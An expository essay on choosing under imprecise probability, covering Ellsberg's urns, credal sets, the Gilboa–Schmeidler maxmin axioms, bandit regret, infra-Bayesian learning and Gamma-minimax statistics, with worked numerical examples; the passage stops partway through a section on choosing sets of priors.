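# Maxmin expected utility, Gamma-minimax and regret: from adversarial bandits to infra-Bayesian decision rules

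## The problem: acting and learning when one probability distribution is not enough

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the result depends on something it does not know. The usual approach represents all of the agent's uncertainty with one probability distribution. Imprecise probability, a branch of decision theory, uses a set of distributions instead, for cases where the agent has too little information to single out one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, such models have a long history and interest in them has been growing. Since about 2020, a small group of researchers has combined these sets with the mathematics of learning by trial and error, under the name infra-Bayesianism.

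### One prior, and bets that no prior fits

An *act* is one of the options open to the agent. A *state* is whatever affects the result but is outside the agent's control, such as the colour of a ball about to be drawn. The *utility* u(a, s) is a number for how good the result of act a is in state s. A *prior* gives each state a probability before the agent sees any evidence. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of its utilities over the states, weighted by those probabilities. The Bayesian rule is to take the act with the highest expected utility.

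*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes situations in which many reasonable people do not choose this way and do not wish to. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) sets out the best-known case, which uses two urns. The first urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The second also holds 100 red and black balls, but the subject isn't told how many of each. Each of four bets names an urn and a colour, and pays $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour. People usually value the two colours equally within each urn, but value both bets on the second urn less than either bet on the first.

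Suppose such a person has a prior that gives red from the second urn probability q, and that utility is simply money. The bet on red is then worth 100q dollars and the bet on black 100(1 − q) dollars. These add up to $100, so at least one must be worth $50 or more. Ordinary risk aversion doesn't make this person's preferences consistent with a prior either. Under a prior, someone who prefers the first urn to the second when betting on red must have q below one half, and someone who prefers it when betting on black must have 1 − q below one half. No prior allows both preferences, because q and 1 − q add up to 1.

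Now suppose the person allows q to be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 and values each bet by its lowest expected payoff over that range. The bets on red and black are then worth $30 each, since red does worst at q = 0.3 and black at q = 0.7. The first urn has no such range, so its bets are still worth $50.

| Bet | Prior q = 0.5 | Prior q = 0.3 | Worst case, q from 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, first urn | $50 | $50 | $50 |
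| Black, first urn | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Red, second urn | $50 | $30 | $30 |
| Black, second urn | $50 | $70 | $30 |

Only the last column matches the pattern that people show. In that column, the two bets on the second urn are worth $30 each, yet someone who holds both is certain of $100. No single prior could produce these values. They arise because no single urn is the worst for both red and black. For the same reason, a person who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to name has an expected payoff of $50 whatever the urn contains. Randomising can therefore beat the best fixed choice when there is a set of priors, which it never does with a single prior.

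The fact that people choose this way does not show that they should. Ellsberg claimed only that the behaviour is "deliberate and orderly" and follows a simple rule that one can write down, so it is hard to dismiss as confusion. In learning theory, the case for sets of distributions rests instead on what a limited agent can know.

### Credal sets and lower expectations

The range of urns is an instance of a *credal set*, a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions that represents an agent's uncertainty. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and closed means that it contains its own limit points. The name comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, and Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around such sets, as Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, recount. The *lower expectation* of a quantity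 f over a credal set K is its smallest expected value there:

E_K[f] = min { E_P[f] : P in K }

The worst-case rule is to choose the act whose utility has the highest lower expectation. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) derived this rule from axioms on preference in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. When K has only one member, it is the same as the Bayesian rule.

Requiring the set to be closed and convex does not affect worst-case values, even though an agent's information need not come in that form. Someone might learn, for instance, that the second urn holds either exactly 30 red balls or exactly 70. If two distributions P and Q are mixed in proportions λ and 1 − λ, the expected value of f under the mixture is λE_P[f] + (1 − λ)E_Q[f]. This is an average of the two expected values, so it is never below the smaller one. Adding mixtures to a set therefore cannot lower its worst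 case. Adding limit points cannot lower it either, because their expected values are limits of values already there. So the pair {0.3, 0.7} and the whole interval from 0.3 to 0.7 give every bet the same worst-case value, and any set can be replaced by its closed convex hull, the smallest closed convex set containing it, without changing worst-case values.

Mathematically, the agent plays a zero-sum game against an opponent, usually called *nature*, who sees the agent's choice and then picks the worst distribution in K. Nature need not be a real agent. In Kosoy's reading, it represents only the agent's caution about the part of its uncertainty to which it can't assign probabilities.

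### Learning over many rounds

An agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of choice can learn from the results. The simplest model of this is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after a row of slot machines. On each round the agent picks an arm, or action, and sees only that arm's reward. In the *stochastic* version, each arm has a fixed reward distribution that the agent does not know, and each reward is drawn from the chosen arm's distribution independently of earlier rounds.

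*Regret* measures how much the agent loses by not knowing those distributions at the start. Over N rounds it is

N × (expected reward of the best arm) − (expected total reward of the agent)

Suppose one of two arms gives an average reward of 0.6 and the other 0.4. An agent that always picks between them at random loses an average of 0.1 per round compared with always choosing the better arm. Its expected regret is 100 after 1,000 rounds and grows in proportion to the number of rounds, N. A learning agent's regret should grow more slowly than N, so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

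The standard method, upper confidence bound (UCB), scores each arm by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries the arm more often. The agent then plays the arm with the highest score. Either the optimistic score was right and the agent has picked a good arm, or it was wrong and the new observation lowers it, which cannot happen very often. For A arms, N rounds and rewards between −1 and +1, Kosoy quotes a bound on UCB's regret of order √(AN log N), and a matching result that every method has some environment in which its regret is at least √(AN)/10. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore about doubles the regret and halves the average regret per round.

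All of this depends on the fixed distributions. Adversarial bandit theory drops them and compares the agent with the best single arm in hindsight, a different benchmark with its own difficulties.

### Realizability

A learner starts from a class of hypotheses about its environment. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is one of them. For a Bayesian learner with a countable class, this means that the prior gives the true environment positive probability. Under a fixed policy, realizability guarantees that the learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

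The essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives a simple example of what can happen when none of a learner's hypotheses is true. A learner watches a sequence of coin flips, believes that the coin has some fixed bias, and at first treats all biases as equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule. If the coin does have a fixed bias, this forecast converges to it. If heads and tails strictly alternate, every hypothesis is false, but the forecast settles at one half, which is a tolerable summary. If the sequence instead runs one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last, the forecast never settles. After 31 flips the learner gives heads a probability of 22/33, just as a run of 32 tails begins. After 63 flips it gives heads 22/65, just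 as a run of 64 heads begins. The forecast keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, and is most wrong at the start of each run.

An agent that is smaller than its world is very unlikely to have the truth among its hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact description of the physical world would need an astronomically large number of states, far more than the agent could compute with. The agent's hardware is also part of that world, so a complete hypothesis would have to include a complete model of the agent itself.

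Other agents can make learning difficult even in a small world. Kosoy and Pathak describe two players, Alice and Bob, who know the rules of their game but not each other's strategy. Each assumes that the other's strategy lies in some class H. But a strategy that learns to do well against everything in H may itself lie outside H, and if Bob plays such a strategy, Alice faces an opponent she had ruled out. The grain of truth problem is to find a broad and natural class that contains the strategies that learn to do well against it. Kosoy and Pathak consider it still open despite some progress.

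A reader of the essay on Bayesianism doubted that a learner needs to be able to simulate the truth, and offered a counterexample. Suppose that an unknown function takes a graph and returns either the size of its largest clique (a set of points all joined to one another) or the size of its largest independent set (a set of points with no joins between them). Computing either is intractable in general. Yet a learner that may choose the graph can identify the function with one query, by submitting a graph in which every point is joined to every other. The largest clique then contains all the points, and the largest independent set contains only one. The reply in the comments accepted the example but called such cases contrived, because it is very hard to imagine a class of hypotheses that someone could write down, that is feasible to learn and that also contains an exact description of the universe.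 That seems right in practice, though it is not a theorem.

The same essay gives an example in which a false assumption loses a Bayesian money. Two yes-or-no questions are independent, and each is equally likely to have either answer. A strong predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask. The Bayesian may decline, or may answer and win $1.10 if right and lose $1 if wrong. Suppose he believes in a single joint distribution over the true answers and Omega's choice, and assumes that his own answers have no bearing on either. Whichever question is asked, at least one answer then has a probability of one half or more under that distribution, so the bet looks worth at least 5 cents and he takes it. But Omega foresees how he would answer each question and asks one he will get wrong whenever there is one, which is three times in four. His real expectation is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1, a loss of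 47.5 cents. An agent whose credal set contains all the ways Omega might choose finds that every plan of answers loses money on average under at least one of them, so it declines.

A Bayesian who gave some weight to the crude hypothesis "bets with Omega lose three times in four" would also learn to decline. So the example is an argument only against priors that leave such hypotheses out. According to the essay, a Bayesian could avoid these losses in a similar way, but only by assuming an odd causal link between his answers and the world.

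### Agnostic guarantees and their limits

The usual response to a hypothesis class that does not contain the truth is *agnostic* learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best member of some class of predictors or strategies. This has worked best in supervised learning, where the learner predicts labels from examples, though even there Kosoy and Pathak cite natural problems that are computationally easy under realizability and intractable without it. Agnostic guarantees are harder to obtain when the learner's actions affect what it sees. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward how to act in an environment that changes state, they usually require an infeasible amount of data. In bandits they are available for small classes of strategies, but Kosoy and Pathak say that the regret grows with the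 square root of the size of the class and that impossibility results are easy to prove for infinite classes.

One can also keep the false hypotheses and accept regret proportional to their distance from the truth. Appel and Kosoy object that this typically requires the model to be nearly right everywhere, while realistic approximations tend to be accurate in some regions and fail in others.

### Infra-Bayesianism

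Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of reinforcement learning for agents whose hypotheses do not describe the world fully. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, began it in a sequence of online posts, which Kosoy discussed in an early interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) dates Appel's "Basic inframeasure theory" to September 2020. Kosoy and Appel wanted to prove that an agent will learn to act well even when no hypothesis in its class is completely true. Each hypothesis therefore assigns to each action a credal set of probability distributions over outcomes, and an ordinary probabilistic model is the case where each set has one member. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* places the theory within imprecise probability. To handle updating, the theory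 generalises credal sets further, to sets of a-measures, which are scaled measures with a constant attached.

Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well. But the people around it may react to what it did earlier in ways it cannot foresee, so it has only a set of distributions for their behavior. The simplest setting for such hypotheses is the *robust bandit*. In each round, the learner picks an arm, and nature picks any distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis assigns to that arm. The learner then sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and collects a reward that depends on the arm and the outcome. Nature may choose differently each round and may take the whole history into account. The learner does not know the credal sets and must learn about them as it plays.

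Realizability is still needed here, but in a much weaker form. A hypothesis is true if it contains whatever nature does, so several can be true at once. The hypothesis that anything may happen is always true, but it is nearly useless because it guarantees so little in the worst case. The agent therefore needs a true hypothesis that is narrow enough to give a useful guarantee.

This raises several problems that build on one another. An agent with a credal set needs a reason to choose by the worst case and a way to compute that choice. When it learns over many rounds, its regret needs a benchmark, which may be the best action in hindsight or the value that the true hypothesis guarantees. A designer must then separate the uncertainty that data can remove from the uncertainty that will remain, find an algorithm that learns what can be learned, and determine which hypothesis classes are learnable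 at all. The last problem is how to update on observations, since an agent that simply conditions each distribution in its set on what it has seen may abandon a plan that it had good reason to make.

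## Choosing by the worst expected value: the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule

The standard case for maximising expected utility starts from preferences. Leonard Savage and others listed conditions on a reasonable person's choices and proved that anyone who meets them all acts as if maximising expected utility under a single prior. In 1989, three years after their working paper, Gilboa and Schmeidler published a similar foundation for the worst-case rule, known as *maxmin expected utility*. They kept most of the classical conditions, weakened one and added another.

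### The axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler use a framework from Anscombe and Aumann that combines two sorts of chance. A *lottery* gives prizes with known probabilities, like a roulette wheel. An *act* assigns a lottery to each state, and the states, like the outcomes of a horse race, have no given probabilities. A *constant act* gives the same lottery in every state. For two acts f and g and a number α between 0 and 1, the *mixture* αf + (1 − α)g is the act that gives f's lottery with probability α and g's with probability 1 − α in each state.

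We write f ≽ g when the agent finds f at least as good as g, f ≻ g when it strictly prefers f, and f ∼ g when it is indifferent. The axioms are conditions on ≽.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | The agent can compare any two acts, and its comparisons are transitive | f ≽ g or g ≽ f; if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h |
| Continuity | No act is so good or so bad that a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else | If f ≻ g ≻ h, then αf + (1 − α)h ≻ g ≻ βf + (1 − β)h for some α, β in (0, 1) |
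| Monotonicity | An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall | If f(s) ≽ g(s) for all s, then f ≽ g |
| Non-degeneracy | The agent is not indifferent between everything | f ≻ g for some f and g |
| Certainty independence | Mixing two acts with the same constant act does not change their order | For constant h and α in (0, 1): f ≻ g exactly when αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h |
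| Uncertainty aversion | Mixing two equally good acts never makes things worse | If f ∼ g, then αf + (1 − α)g ≽ f |

The classical independence axiom is certainty independence with h allowed to be any act. The urn bets show why that is too strong here. The agent who values the bets on red and black from the second urn at $30 each is indifferent between them, so full independence would require the agent to remain indifferent when each is mixed half and half with the bet on black. But mixing red with black amounts to naming a colour by the toss of a coin, which is worth $50, while mixing black with black leaves the bet on black, worth $30.

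The bet on black hedged the bet on red but not itself. A constant act pays the same in every state, so it hedges nothing, which is why certainty independence allows only constant acts. Gilboa and Schmeidler add that people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily, and so are less likely to reverse their preferences when they meet one. The uncertainty aversion axiom determines whether the agent likes or dislikes hedges, which certainty independence leaves open.

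Their theorem concerns all the axioms except non-degeneracy. A preference relation satisfies them exactly when there are a utility function u, which values lotteries by their expected utility, and a nonempty, closed, convex set C of probability distributions over states, such that

f ≽ g exactly when min { E_P[u(f)] : P in C } ≥ min { E_P[u(g)] : P in C }

The function u is unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit. Non-degeneracy makes C unique as well, because it rules out an agent that is indifferent between everything, which any set would fit. Ozdenoren and co-authors later derived the same rule for Savage's simpler acts, which lead directly from states to outcomes, so the result does not depend on having a roulette wheel.

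Because the agent gives up full independence, its valuations are no longer additive, so the two bets on the second urn are worth more to it together than apart. If someone offers it each bet for $40 on separate occasions, and it considers each offer by itself, it refuses both and forgoes a sure gain of $20, though it would have bought the pair for $80. Failures of independence also cause trouble for an agent that chooses in stages.

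The agent is at least safe from a *Dutch book*, a collection of bets that are each acceptable alone but together lose money whatever happens. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003), in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, give a short proof. If several bets together lose in every state, their total has a negative expected value under any distribution P in the credal set. At least one of the bets must then have a negative expected value under P. That bet's lower expectation is also negative, so the agent would have turned it down.

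### How the axioms produce a set of distributions

The proof first turns preferences into numbers. Among constant acts, certainty independence is the full independence axiom, so the classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern supplies the utility function u over lotteries. Every act also has a constant act that the agent likes exactly as much, and the utility of that constant act can serve as the act's score. By monotonicity, the score depends only on the list of utilities that the act yields in the various states. Call such a list a and its score I(a). The axioms give I the following properties:

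- If a ≥ b in every state, then I(a) ≥ I(b).
- I(λa) = λI(a) for any λ ≥ 0, and I(a + c) = I(a) + c for any constant c.
- I(a + b) ≥ I(a) + I(b).

Certainty independence gives the rules for scaling and adding constants, and uncertainty aversion gives the inequality for sums. When I(a) = I(b), the agent is indifferent between a and b, so their half-and-half mixture scores at least as high as either, and doubling gives the inequality. When I(a) is larger, adding the constant I(a) − I(b) to b makes the scores equal. The same argument then applies, and subtracting the constant gives the inequality for the original a and b.

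If the last property were an equality, the function I would be linear, and a linear function with the other properties is an expectation under one distribution. With the inequality, I is concave, and a concave function of this kind is the minimum of the linear functions that lie on or above it. It remains to show that those linear functions are expectations.

Take a list b with I(b) > 0. Let D₁ contain every list that scores more than 1. Let D₂ contain the lists that are nowhere above 1, the lists that are nowhere above b/I(b), and all mixtures of these. A mixture in D₂ scores no more than α + (1 − α)I(b/I(b)), which equals 1, so D₁ and D₂ do not overlap. Both are convex, so a hyperplane separates them. The linear function that defines the hyperplane turns out, after scaling, to give the constant list 1 the value 1 and to give no non-negative list a negative value. It is therefore the expectation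 under some distribution P_b, and the separation implies

E_{P_b}[a] ≥ I(a) for every list a, and E_{P_b}[b] = I(b)

If a list's score is zero or less, we first add a constant to make the score positive. Let C be the closed convex hull of these distributions. Each list's expected value is at least its score under every distribution in C, and equals its score under at least one, so I(a) is the lower expectation of a over C.

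Another separation argument shows that C is unique. If two different closed convex sets represented the same preferences, one of them would contain a distribution P outside the other. Some act would then have a lower expected utility under P than under every member of the other set. That act would be exactly as good as a different constant act under each set, so the two sets could not represent the same preferences.

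### Whether the set is a belief or a piece of information

In this theorem, the set of priors is derived from the agent's choices. With two states, two bets are enough to find it. Suppose an agent values a bet that pays 1 unit of utility in state 1 at 0.2, and a bet that pays 1 unit in state 2 at 0.3. Its set then consists of every probability of state 1 from 0.2 to 0.7. With more states, bets on single events may not be enough because, as Gilboa and Schmeidler point out, two different sets can have the same lowest probability for every event. Telling them apart may require acts with several different payoffs.

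Gilboa and Schmeidler also suggest reading C as the set of distributions that a statistician considers possible. The theorem then supports the minimax criterion that Abraham Wald proposed for statistics. But the axioms don't connect C with what the agent has learned. Someone who knows only that the second urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, might choose as if the share of red were between 0.3 and 0.7.

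Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, make that connection explicit. Their agent ranks pairs (P, f), where P is a set of distributions that the agent knows contains the true one and f is an act. Axioms parallel to those above again yield the worst-case rule, but the minimum runs over a selected set σ(P). Two further axioms ensure that σ(P) lies inside P. Under the first, when P has a single member, the agent cares only about the lottery over prizes that the act produces. Under the second, if f is at least as good as g under each distribution in P taken separately, f is also at least as good under P as a whole.

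If σ(P) is all of P, the agent is as pessimistic as its information allows. If σ(P) is a single distribution, the agent maximises expected utility. With still more axioms, the selected set takes the form

σ(P) = (1 − ε){s(P)} + εP

Here s(P) is the Steiner point of P, a kind of centre, and ε runs from 0 to 1. When P is the interval from 0.2 to 0.7, s(P) is the midpoint 0.45 and σ(P) runs from 0.45 − 0.25ε to 0.45 + 0.25ε. A larger ε means more aversion to imprecision, which is separate from the aversion to risk captured by u. Gajdos and colleagues do not assume that a smaller set is always better for the agent, since news can be perfectly precise and still bad, such as the news that the worst state is certain.

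Infra-Bayesianism is closer to this model than to the 1989 one. A hypothesis specifies the credal set, and the agent takes the minimum over all of it, so σ(P) = P. The axioms show that such an agent is coherent, but they also allow smaller choices of σ(P), so the case for using the whole set has to come from what a learner can and cannot find out.

The 1989 theorem also differs from infra-Bayesianism in using the same set C over states for every act. This requires that the agent's decision not affect the state, a condition Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, calls act-state independence. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses have a separate set for each action. They fit into the older framework if each state specifies what would happen under every action, but this makes the state space much larger.

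### Three acts and one unknown probability

Suppose there are two states, and the probability p of state 1 may be anything from 0.2 to 0.7. The agent can choose f, which gives 10 units of utility in state 1; g, which gives 8 in state 2; or h, which gives 4 in either state.

| Act | Expected utility | Lowest | At p = 0.45 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 10p | 2 | 4.5 | 7 |
| g | 8(1 − p) | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
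| h | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Maxmin expected utility picks h, even though h is not the best act at any value of p. At p = 4/9, f and g are both worth 40/9, or about 4.44. f is worth more than that when p is higher, and g is when p is lower, so at least one of them is always worth more than h, which is worth 4.

If the agent randomises, playing f with probability w and g otherwise, it expects 10w in state 1 and 8(1 − w) in state 2. These are equal at w = 4/9, where it expects 4.44 whatever p is. It cannot guarantee more, because at p = 4/9 no act, and so no mixture, is worth more than 4.44. This mixture is therefore a best response to p = 4/9, the *least favourable prior* in this problem. Randomising raises the guarantee by only 0.44, but it also makes the worst-case choice one that some Bayesian could make.

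This gain depends on Nature choosing p before it sees how the coin lands. If Nature could choose afterwards, the mixture would be worth (4/9) × 2 + (5/9) × 2.4, or about 2.22, and h would be better. Similarly, after the toss the agent holds either f or g, which it values at 2 and 2.4 under its own rule, and it would like to exchange either of them for h.

Gajdos and colleagues describe less pessimistic agents, who value f at 4.5 − 2.5ε and g at 4.4 − 2ε. Both values equal 4 at ε = 0.2, so without randomisation such an agent picks f when ε is below 0.2 and h when it is above.

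### What other rules choose

A Bayesian with the prior p = 0.45 picks f, but would pick g if p were below about 0.444. The choice is fragile because the agent has no particular reason to prefer 0.45 to 0.44. Troffaes gives this lack of robustness as the reason for looking beyond expected utility when information is poor.

*E-admissibility*, which Levi proposed, keeps every act that maximises expected utility under at least one distribution in the credal set. Here it keeps f and g but rejects h, the act that maxmin selects. *Maximality*, Walley's rule, rejects an act only if some other act has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. It keeps all three acts here, because f is better than h only when p is above 0.4, g is better than h only when p is below 0.5, and neither f nor g is better than the other under every distribution.

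*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) compares maxmin with *minimax expected regret*, which is based on how far each act falls short of the best one available in each state. The best payoffs are 10 in state 1 and 8 in state 2, so the regrets in states 1 and 2 are 0 and 8 for f, 10 and 0 for g, and 6 and 4 for h. Over the credal set, the largest expected regret is 6.4 for f, 7 for g and 5.4 for h, so this rule also picks h.

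Troffaes works through a coin toss with six options, where the probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. Maxmin selects an option that pays a constant 2.35. E-admissibility selects three others, and maximality selects those three plus the constant option. Schervish and colleagues give an example almost identical to the one with f, g and h, with the same pattern of choices.

E-admissibility and maximality no longer disagree once the agent may randomise. The mixture of f and g is worth 4.44 at every p and h is worth 4, so maximality now rejects h, as E-admissibility does. Schervish and colleagues credit Walley with the general result that the two rules agree whenever the credal set is closed and the set of options contains all its mixtures.

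Maxmin and E-admissibility still differ over independence. If neither of two acts is E-admissible, no mixture of them is, because under each distribution the mixture's expected utility lies between theirs. Maxmin rejects both f and g but chooses a mixture of them. In return, maxmin ranks all acts and normally selects one. E-admissibility permits both f and g without choosing between them, so the agent may end up with a guarantee of 2 when 4 was available. However, E-admissibility responds to information in a more orderly way. Troffaes notes that a smaller credal set never enlarges the set of options that E-admissibility or maximality permits, whereas maxmin tends to select a single decision even when the agent is completely ignorant.

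Regret has a different drawback, which is that the ranking of two acts can depend on which other acts are available. If we add an act k that pays 20 in state 1 and loses 10 in state 2, the best payoff in state 1 becomes 20, and the largest expected regrets become 9.4 for f, 12.4 for h, 14 for g and 14.4 for k. The agent switches from h to f even though it does not choose k. Maxmin still chooses h, since k's lower expectation is −4. One of the axioms that characterise the regret rule limits this dependence. As *Maximin Safety* (2015) explains, adding an act that is not strictly the best in any state leaves the ranking unchanged. Here k affects the ranking only because it is the best in state 1.

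Regret does satisfy a form of the independence axiom that maxmin violates. If every act on the menu is mixed with the same act h in the same proportions, all the regrets shrink by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. Each rule therefore violates a different part of the classical theory. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, thinks consistency across menus is the part to give up. In his view, a rational agent facing ambiguity seeks robust choices, which depend on context, and aversion to ambiguity is only a "semi-rational response" that appears when one insists on consistency.

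### Objections, and the rules they led to

Critics of maxmin often complain that the width of the set is arbitrary. *Knightian uncertainty a rejection of the MMEU rule*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an extreme example. An agent knows that a tennis match between two very unequal players has ended, but not which player was stronger, so it holds that the probability that Anabel won is either 0 or 1. A bookmaker offers odds of a billion to one on whichever player the agent names. The agent declines, because a bet on either player loses the stake in the worst case.

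The example fails as stated because the agent may choose the player by tossing a coin. It then wins with probability one half whoever won the match, which makes the bet excellent. The objection returns if the bookmaker names the player, but a narrower set resolves it. With ε = 0.9, for instance, the formula of Gajdos and colleagues gives Anabel a lowest probability of 0.05, so the agent accepts any odds better than 19 to 1. Someone still has to choose ε. Gilboa and Schmeidler can answer that the set's width is not arbitrary in their theorem, because the agent's choices reveal it. That is a good answer for an economist describing people, but it doesn't much help a designer who must decide what set to give a machine.

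The same essay contains a game meant to show that maxmin is not really cautious. There are two boxes, each with drawers A and B, and the agent doesn't know which box it faces. Drawer B pays $2 or $10 depending on the box. In the worse box, drawer A loses $1,000 with 99% probability, but otherwise pays a prize so large that its expected value is still higher than drawer B's. A maxmin agent assumes the worse box and opens drawer A. The essay concludes that caution belongs in the utility function, where a ruinous loss can count for more than its value in dollars.

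This is correct about known risks. The 1989 axioms make the agent an ordinary expected utility maximiser wherever it knows the probabilities, so the rule does not protect it from drawer A. But risk aversion in the utility function cannot fully replace the rule, since no degree of it explains the preference for the urn with known contents. The essay also objects that a maxmin agent plays defensively forever, however favourable its environment turns out to be. This is true if the set is fixed, but an agent that learns can discard hypotheses as evidence comes in.

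I find the remaining objection harder to dismiss.

Only the worst member of the set counts, however well an act does under the others. For example, an act j that pays 2 in state 1 and 8.6 in state 2 is worth 3.98 at p = 0.7, while h pays 4, so maxmin prefers h. Yet j is better than h for every p below about 0.697, which is nearly all of the interval, and at p = 0.2 it is worth 7.28. Defenders of maxmin can reply that this means little to an agent with no way of weighting the values of p. But many people would still take j, and several rival theories allow them to.

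The simplest is *alpha-maxmin*, which goes back to Hurwicz in 1951. It values an act at α times its lowest expected utility plus 1 − α times its highest. This gives f a value of 7 − 5α and g a value of 6.4 − 4α, so the agent picks f when α is below 0.6 and h when it is above. With two states, the formula matches Gajdos and colleagues' when α = (1 + ε)/2, but with more states they generally differ. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020) notes that alpha-maxmin need not satisfy uncertainty aversion, because an agent that gives weight to the best case may dislike a hedge.

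*Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) compares the worst and best cases separately. One act is at least as good as another only if it does at least as well both in the worst case over a set C and in the best case over a set D. If both sets are the interval from 0.2 to 0.7, the agent cannot rank any two of f, g and h, because the acts with better worst cases have poorer best cases.

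*Variational preferences*, from Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), replace the sharp edge of the set with a penalty c(P) that nature pays for choosing the distribution P:

V(f) = min over all P of { E_P[u(f)] + c(P) }

Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside C and infinite outside it. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) attributes the difference between the two rules to a weaker form of certainty independence. When two acts are mixed with the same constant act, replacing that constant act with another must still preserve their order, but changing the proportions may now reverse it. Caution can therefore grow with the stakes. With a penalty of 200(p − 0.45)², f is worth 4.375, g 4.32 and h 4, so the agent picks f. If every payoff is ten times larger, f is worth 32.5, g 36 and h 40, so the agent picks h. A maxmin agent's choice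 would stay the same, because multiplying all the payoffs by ten multiplies every lower expectation by ten.

The *smooth ambiguity* model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) has no minimum in it. The agent has a prior μ over the distributions themselves and values an act at

V(f) = E_μ[ φ(E_P[u(f)]) ]

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, this is expected utility under the average distribution. If φ is concave, poor distributions count for more than good ones, but every distribution to which μ gives weight has some influence. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) gives conditions under which the smooth value stays within a fixed distance of expected utility under the average distribution, whatever the act. Maxmin has no such bound. It values f at 2.5 less than a Bayesian with p = 0.45 does, and at 25 less when the payoffs are ten times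 as large. The smooth model pays for its milder behaviour with the prior μ, which an agent with nothing but a credal set does not have.

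## Computing a Gamma-minimax decision, with and without data

The acts compared so far are single choices. But an agent often sees evidence, such as a test result, before it acts, so it has to choose a plan that assigns an action to each possible observation. Since the 1950s, statisticians have studied how to choose such plans for a set of priors instead of a single prior. Their worst-case rule is called *Gamma-minimax*, after the Greek letter Γ that stands for the set.

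### Loss, risk and the criterion

Statisticians usually work with losses instead of utilities. Let L(θ, a) be the loss from action a in state θ. The agent sees an observation X, and it knows how X is distributed in each state. A *decision procedure* δ assigns an action, or a lottery over actions, to each possible value of X. The *risk function* of δ gives its expected loss in each state, and the *Bayes risk* of δ under a prior π is the average of the risk function over the states:

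R(θ, δ) = E[ L(θ, δ(X)) | θ ]

r(π, δ) = E_π[ R(θ, δ) ]

A Gamma-minimax procedure has the smallest worst-case Bayes risk over Γ. That smallest value is

V = min over δ of max { r(π, δ) : π in Γ }

If Γ contains one prior, Gamma-minimax is the ordinary Bayesian rule. If Γ contains every prior, the worst one puts all its weight on the state where the risk is highest, since an average of risks cannot exceed the largest. Gamma-minimax is then Wald's minimax rule, which minimizes the highest risk across states and uses no prior information.

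Qiu and Luedtke (2020), in *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge*, credit the Gamma-minimax idea to a 1951 paper by Herbert Robbins. Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic (2022), in *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors*, trace its later development through a 1952 paper by I. J. Good, work on particular families of distributions in the 1970s, and a branch of robust Bayesian statistics in which a group at Purdue University took a leading part. They recommend James Berger's writings of 1984 and 1985 for a full discussion. Vidakovic's tutorial *Γ-Minimax* (2000) explains the practical motive, which is that people can seldom state a prior exactly but can often state a family of priors that reflects what they believe.

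Gamma-minimax coincides with maxmin expected utility when utility is minus the loss, because the act with the highest lower expectation of utility then has the smallest worst expected loss. With data, each procedure δ becomes an act that yields −R(θ, δ) in state θ. The formula is the same, but the choice is now among whole plans. Economists had hinted at this analogy since Gilboa and Schmeidler's paper. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues worked out the conditions under which the two approaches are equivalent in *Ambiguity and robust statistics* (2013).

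The agent makes this choice before it sees X. An agent that solved the problem afresh after seeing X might choose differently.

### Choosing the set of priors

The simplest Γ bounds a single probability, as when an expert puts the chance of a fault between 0.3 and 0.6. Qiu and Luedtke allow bounds on the expected values of any finite number of functions of the unknown distribution. Such *moment constraints* can limit the prior mean of a quantity, or the prior probability that it lies in a certain range. A mixture of two priors that satisfy the constraints also satisfies them, so Γ is convex.

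*Epsilon-contamination* starts from a prior π₀ that the agent mostly trusts and allows a share ε of it to be wrong in any way:

Γ = { (1 − ε)π₀ + εQ : Q any distribution }

If π₀ gives a fault probability 0.5 and ε is 0.2, the probability of a fault can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

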